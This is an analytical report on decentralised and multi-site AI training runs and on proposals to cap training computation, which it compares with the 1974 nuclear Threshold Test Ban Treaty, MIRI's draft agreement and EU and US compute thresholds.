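In 2025 Prime Intellect did the same with reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model on a network that anyone could join. Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips because most of them only have to download the model, attempt tasks and send back the results. They can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for the latest version. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those attempting tasks used four times as much computation as those doing the training.

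However, INTELLECT-2 depended on an earlier large run. Its starting model was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and pretraining an Alibaba model of that size took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 60 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run, which suggests that splitting a run across sites is still inconvenient even for the people who are best at it.

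*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what appears to be the largest public pretraining run over the internet so far. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, more than a hobbyist would normally have.

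Every participant trained for 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and saved the rest for later rounds. Because strangers could join, a program checked whether their contributions improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded useful work. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, which kept the chips working 94.5 per cent of the time. But at the download speed they give, 500 megabits per second, collecting everyone's changes would take about ten minutes. That speed may be per chip. Even with a ten-minute wait, the chips would have worked more than 60 per cent of the time.

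The model is respectable but dated. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained with nearly twice as much computation. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 per cent, below Llama 2's 84.3. The models were trained on different data, so these scores can't show exactly how much the slow links reduced quality.

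Consumer hardware can take part too. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run by 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics chips. The run split the model across the chips, so no chip needed enough memory to hold all of it. The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters and took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

### How large pooled runs could become

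Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a thousand times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Companies have probably done larger runs since then, but they seldom publish the figures. Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta could in theory do all of Covenant-72B's computation in under half an hour, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the centre's speed.

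In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and came out sixteen months later, a growth rate of a little under fivefold a year. At that rate pooled runs would never catch up. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that the 20-fold rate will continue.

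Plenty of chips exist outside the largest data centres, which Epoch AI estimated held less than 2 per cent of all AI computing power. Many of these chips may sit idle for long periods, but getting their owners to contribute them is difficult. To judge how many owners might do so, Epoch AI looked at two networks that very large numbers of people had already joined. Folding@home used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, and Bitcoin pays people to run specialised machines.

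| Run or possible run | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 times |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 times |
| 100 days on a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10^25 | 44 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times |
| AI chips worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^27 | 6,300 times |

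The Bitcoin figure is an estimate of what similar spending, about $30 billion, would buy in AI chips. Bitcoin's own machines can't train models. Bitcoin miners also earn money directly from what their machines produce, while a pooled training project has to find another way to pay contributors, especially if it gives the model away. Folding@home therefore seems the better guide for the next few years. Epoch AI thinks pooled projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

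### One company with several data centres

A company that links its own data centres already has the chips and can pay for fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The main reason to split a run is electricity, since it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites than several gigawatts at one.

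Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP that would need 10 gigawatts. Its hypothetical design puts data centres beside 23 American gas power plants with spare capacity and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each training step would take about 5 seconds to calculate, and the sites would then have a quarter of a second to exchange updates to the model. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, this would require links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would still add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres, and the run would take at most 5 per cent longer than at a single site.

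This plan doesn't need DiLoCo, because the sites exchange changes after every step, as they would in one building. Another reason it may be optimistic is that the fibre between sites isn't the only limit on very large runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concluded that, with present technology, moving data takes so long that runs of up to three months become inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

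Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power there. More sites mean more permits and more connections that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication. But methods like Decoupled DiLoCo give companies another reason to divide their chips into independent groups, since a broken chip then interrupts only its own group. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight independent groups spent 88 per cent of their time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for one large group.

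Splitting a training run across many sites does not make it smaller. Epoch AI's hypothetical company would still need about 3.7 million chips, and each of its 23 sites would use at least 300 megawatts, more than the 240 megawatts Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas.

### What this means for the chokepoint

Distributed training removes the need for one large site, but not for the computation. Similarly, moving uranium centrifuges from one hall into ten doesn't change the total enrichment work. A state can't divide a nuclear test this way, because ten one-kiloton explosions don't replace one ten-kiloton explosion. A monitoring network that detects every large explosion therefore detects every large test, but inspectors who visit only the largest data centres could miss a large training run.

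The chokepoint is the total computation, so a cap has to count the computation at every site. Otherwise, a company could exceed the limit by using two data centres. Governments would also need to know who owns large numbers of chips, and some proposals limit how many chips anyone may connect without monitoring. Splitting a run across sites makes it harder to notice, but the owner still has to obtain the chips and power them for months.

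Pooled runs are also harder to regulate because nobody is clearly in charge of the computation. In the Pluralis-8B run, no participant ever had the complete weights. A government could act against the organisers, but the contributors might live in dozens of countries, including some outside the treaty. But a project that has to recruit strangers can't easily stay secret.

How much this matters depends on the level of the cap. Pooled runs don't threaten a cap near today's frontier. But if the cap were 10^24 FLOP, Covenant-72B would have used almost half of it, and a network as fast as Folding@home could do 20 times that much computation in 100 days. If algorithms also become ten times as efficient in three years, a pooled run the size of Covenant-72B could then stay under the cap and still produce a model that would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining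 used.

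## Setting a limit: explosive yield and training computation compared

Either limit needs a number and a rule for what counts towards it. In 1974 the American and Soviet governments chose 150 kilotons, which let weapon designers continue most of their work. The most detailed proposal for AI would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. Such a strict limit would prevent much more than the 1974 limit did, but it would be harder to enforce and would probably fail within a few years without further rules on chips and research.

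### Where the 150 kilotons came from

Both countries had exploded much larger devices. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts Castle Bravo, the 1954 American test whose fallout reached the Japanese fishing boat, at 15,000 kilotons and the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961 at about 50,000. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* says both countries carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s.

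Ernest Graves, an American general involved in the negotiations, recalled that the original proposal was a limit of 50 kilotons. The weapon laboratories concluded that this would make it hard to improve their designs. With continued testing, designers might halve a warhead's weight for the same yield, which would allow a smaller and cheaper missile. Graves and the laboratories argued against the proposal, and the limit became 150 kilotons. This is one participant's memory, but it fits what happened afterwards.

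The limit stopped both countries from testing new warheads of more than a fraction of a megaton, and FAS credits it with reducing the explosive force of new weapons. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded in the *Executive Summary* of a 1988 report that the three test treaties signed by then had "not prevented the development of new types of warheads and bombs".

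*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that supporters of arms control thought the treaty's limit was much too high, while sceptics feared it would preserve a Soviet lead in very powerful warheads.

The treaty gave both governments almost 21 months to prepare before the limit took effect, from July 1974 to the end of March 1976. Graves had wanted 18 months, and used the time for a hurried programme of large tests. A training cap announced that far ahead would give AI developers the same reason to hurry, and the result would be worse because they could keep using the models they had trained.

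### Measuring close to the limit

For years the American government couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately enough to be sure they obeyed the treaty. Officials said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons probably had a true yield between 75 and 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5.

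Some of the error came from geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site transmits them well, so applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test overestimates its yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed this mistake for false claims of Soviet cheating. The Reagan administration had called some Soviet tests a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, whose best yield estimates could be above 150 kilotons, and about as many American ones. Random error alone would produce such results if both countries often tested close to the limit.

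Designers couldn't predict yields exactly either. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1990 they added a protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site by recording the shock wave in the surrounding rock.

A cap on training computation would be easier to obey than a limit on explosive yield, but harder to verify from abroad. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts and stop the run at the limit, so it can avoid exceeding the cap by accident. A foreign government can't work out the total from a distance and would need the chip records, or inspectors in the building, from the start of the run.

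### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft agreement proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

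| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Forbidden |

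Article IV of a related draft, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same numbers but treats 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. Both versions go well beyond the 1974 treaty, which did not let one country veto another's test below the limit.

Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent. They argue that the 150-kiloton limit somewhat hindered the development of larger "city buster" warheads, and that a cap on training runs should likewise hinder the development of dangerous models, since more capable models have generally needed larger runs. The comparison is reasonable, but yield measures a weapon's destructive energy, whereas FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. Two models trained with the same FLOP can differ enormously in what they can do.

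The draft acknowledges this. It prefers limiting capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and finding out afterward may be too late. It calls computation "an available proxy".

No one knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. The team therefore chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier, which also leaves some room for algorithms to improve in the year or two before an agreement could take effect. It acknowledges that it is gambling that this much computation, with the methods and data of that time, is not enough for superintelligence.

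Scher and colleagues cite two treaties to show that states will accept limits below what they already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The draft is less strict than either treaty. Like a test ban, which leaves existing weapons in place, it would let people keep using the 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, partly because nobody can recall published weights.

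### What sixteen chips can do

The draft would allow groups of chips outside monitored buildings only up to the power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so sixteen can do about 1.6 × 10^16. The time a run takes is:

time = FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 × share of peak speed achieved)

At full speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 625,000 seconds, or about a week. Real runs don't reach full speed, so the table repeats the calculation at 40 per cent of it. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish the same run in 90 days at that efficiency. The bottom two rows are thresholds in European and Californian law.

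| FLOP | 16 chips at full use | 16 chips at 40% use | Chips needed to finish in 90 days at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7 days | 18 days | 3 |
| 10^23 | 72 days | 6 months | 32 |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years | 320 |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 50 years | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 500 years | 32,000 |

Scher and colleagues also estimate about a week and two years, but they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, and run at half their peak speed. With 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed, the forbidden run would take two and a half years, so breaking the rule with sixteen chips would be slow under either assumption.

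Some readers found the chip limit too strict. The largest runs known in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and sixteen H100s at half speed would take almost 2,000 years to complete one. These readers argued that since such runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, a treaty could allow 64 chips outside monitored buildings. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, those chips would take about 50 years to match one of those runs.

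The reply was that the relevant run is the forbidden one of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller. A developer could finish it in six months with 64 chips running at full capacity. This defends the chip limit only if 10^24 FLOP is the right cap, and the case for that cap rests on uncertainty. But the objection also has a weakness. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a tenfold margin would last about two years.

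The stricter cap is also harder to police. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A secret 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,000 chips, well above the number they think could probably be found, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 320. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that groups of sixteen chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

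Test-ban negotiators also had to decide how low to set the limit. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment considered explosions above 10 kilotons easy to monitor and those below 1 or 2 kilotons very hard, because a state could muffle them or pass them off as mining blasts. It suggested starting at about 10 kilotons and lowering the limit as the monitoring network proved reliable. An AI treaty could also start with a high limit and lower it later, but developers could meanwhile train models larger than the later limit would allow, and keep them after it took effect.

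### What counts as an explosion or a run

The comprehensive ban of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion, but the NPT Briefing Book's text of the basic obligations gives no technical definition of an explosion. States have disagreed ever since about whether very small releases of energy count, and the American accusations against Russia and China concern such tests. The 1974 treaty avoided this dispute because its limit was 150 kilotons, which is clearly an explosion. A complete ban moves the limit to the yields that are hardest to detect, but some vagueness is tolerable because those yields matter little for advanced weapons.

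A complete ban on AI training isn't practical, because spam filters and medical scanners depend on it too. An AI treaty therefore needs a numerical limit on training computation and a rule for what counts towards it.

The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve the official size of a run by switching to 8-bit numbers. A training run is any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

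This definition is broad, but the limits apply to each run, and nothing in the articles on definitions and training adds successive runs on the same weights together. A developer could therefore split a long post-training run into several that each obey the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones if each was above 10^22 FLOP, but runs just under that would need no approval. The sixteen-chip limit partly makes up for the loose definition, because a hundred such runs would take two years with the chips at full use.

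Nuclear negotiators had an easier problem because two explosions a month apart don't make one larger explosion. Their 1990 protocol could therefore add up only explosions that are almost simultaneous and close together. A limit on training computation would also have to add up runs made at different times, since two runs a month apart can together produce a better model.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count much more of the computation behind a model. They start from an output and include every computation that could have changed it. The total for a student model trained on another model's answers would include the computation behind its teacher, so distillation could no longer hide most of the work. But it is hard to decide where to stop counting. Much of the web now contains text written by AI, so the total for a new model trained on web pages would include a little of the computation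 behind nearly every popular model before it.

Exempting useful activities creates another gap. The 1974 treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* (1976) explains that peaceful devices and weapons use essentially the same technology. The two governments closed the gap with a second treaty that applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions. MIRI's draft would instead let officials authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A narrow medical model may be safer than a general one, whereas a peaceful bomb was no safer than a weapon, but inspectors would have to check that the model stayed narrow.

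### Why the draft also restricts chips and research

A cap on training alone would leave developers free to use better algorithms, existing models, and chips spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues try to address all three.

The thresholds can change. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could block the change. The 150-kiloton limit had no such procedure and didn't need one, because a kiloton always does the same damage, while the same amount of computation trains a better model every year.

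Lowering the cap works only for a while. After three years of threefold annual gains, sixteen chips could do what 432 can do today. By the table above, that is more than enough to match a current 10^24 run within 90 days, without anyone having to declare anything. To keep the original level of protection, the treaty would have to require monitoring of groups of chips with less combined computing power than a single H100. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

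The draft would therefore restrict research as well. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and states would forbid most work on better ways of training general models. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That seems optimistic, because a new algorithm can sometimes be tested in a small job on a few chips, and coding agents now help more people run such tests.

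Each state would have 120 days to list every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and move it to a declared building. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The rule also applies to chips at separate sites if they work on one task, so in principle it covers training that uses the communication-saving methods. In practice, someone could hide twenty groups of sixteen, which would total the 320 chips in the table. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists follow-up papers on distributed training and on research restrictions, which are probably the two weakest points in the plan.

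The draft would still allow models to reason for longer when they are used. Its restrictions on methods don't cover techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues accept this because controlling everyday use would be far more intrusive, and they hope to stop training before any model becomes dangerous to run.

It is hard to call the training run the chokepoint in this scheme, because the treaty constrains developers mainly through the chips, which are expensive and specialised and have a physical location. The FLOP cap gives inspectors a limit on what the chips may be used for, and the research ban keeps that limit from going out of date. Scher and colleagues similarly write that limiting only computation or only algorithms would let capabilities improve through the other. The nuclear test ban could deny newcomers a reliable thermonuclear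 weapon without this kind of supporting measure.

### Thresholds that bring duties

No government has adopted a training cap. Existing laws use training computation to determine which developers have extra duties, with thresholds 10 to 100 times MIRI's limit.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | Training is forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
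| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, including later training | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report serious safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be illegal under the first rule and fall below the thresholds in all the others. The state laws apply a revenue test as well as a computation test, placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

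A mistake also does less harm under these laws than it would under a ban. If a harmless model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer has some extra work to do, and the EU's rules let the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk. A ban would keep a harmless model above the limit from being built at all. A rough measure can therefore be good enough for deciding which developers have extra duties but not for deciding which models to ban.

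### Criticism and defence of computation as a measure

This distinction matters in the debate over FLOP thresholds. MIRI's team cites 2024 work by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, one of the thresholds' best-known critics, for several limitations it accepts: better data or algorithms can let a smaller run produce a stronger model, the effects of later training and inference are uncertain, and nobody has fully settled how to count the operations.

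Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training computation is nevertheless the most suitable measure currently available, because it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can quantify it. They defend it as a way to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly calls thresholds imperfect but one of the best options for triggering a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts computation in *Measuring Training Compute* as a stopgap until more direct measures of capability are ready. None of these arguments justifies banning all training above a threshold.

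Events since 2024 have mostly favoured the critics. OpenAI made GPT-5 with less training computation than GPT-4.5, later training has sometimes used more computation than pretraining, and longer reasoning can replace part of both. California's law addresses only one of these problems, by counting later training. In August 2025, expert participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) broadly supported using several types of threshold but disagreed about the role of computation.

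Heim and Koessler are still right on their main practical point, that regulators can know the size of a run before the model exists, when its capability can't yet be tested. MIRI's team adds that computation would track capability better if a treaty also stopped algorithms from improving. That is true, but the cap's accuracy would then depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

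### Declaring runs instead of forbidding them

A more modest agreement would require governments to tell each other about large runs but not to stop them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines one between the United States and China, in which each would declare any run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Daley calls such warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still useful because it makes a surprise less likely.

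The 1974 treaty is somewhat encouraging because, besides limiting yields, it committed the two countries to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on past explosions. According to FAS, this was the first time either had agreed to give the other information about its nuclear testing programme.

Monitoring would still expose secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. These numbers were based on how much doubt each government would accept, not on seismology. Inspections were also an opportunity to spy. Daley expects the exposure of secrets to be a worse problem in AI, because better tools for analysing chip records would reveal more trade secrets as well as more cheating.

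Substitutes for large runs do less damage to a declaration agreement than to a cap. If a company makes a much better model with a run below the declaration threshold, the other side gets no warning, but it has not given up any of its own work and can still respond with a larger run. Under a cap, the country that obeyed would fall behind.

The leading country might not sign. Daley's bargain assumes that a temporary lead in AI won't turn into lasting dominance. A leader that believes otherwise would expect a warning to help only its rival.
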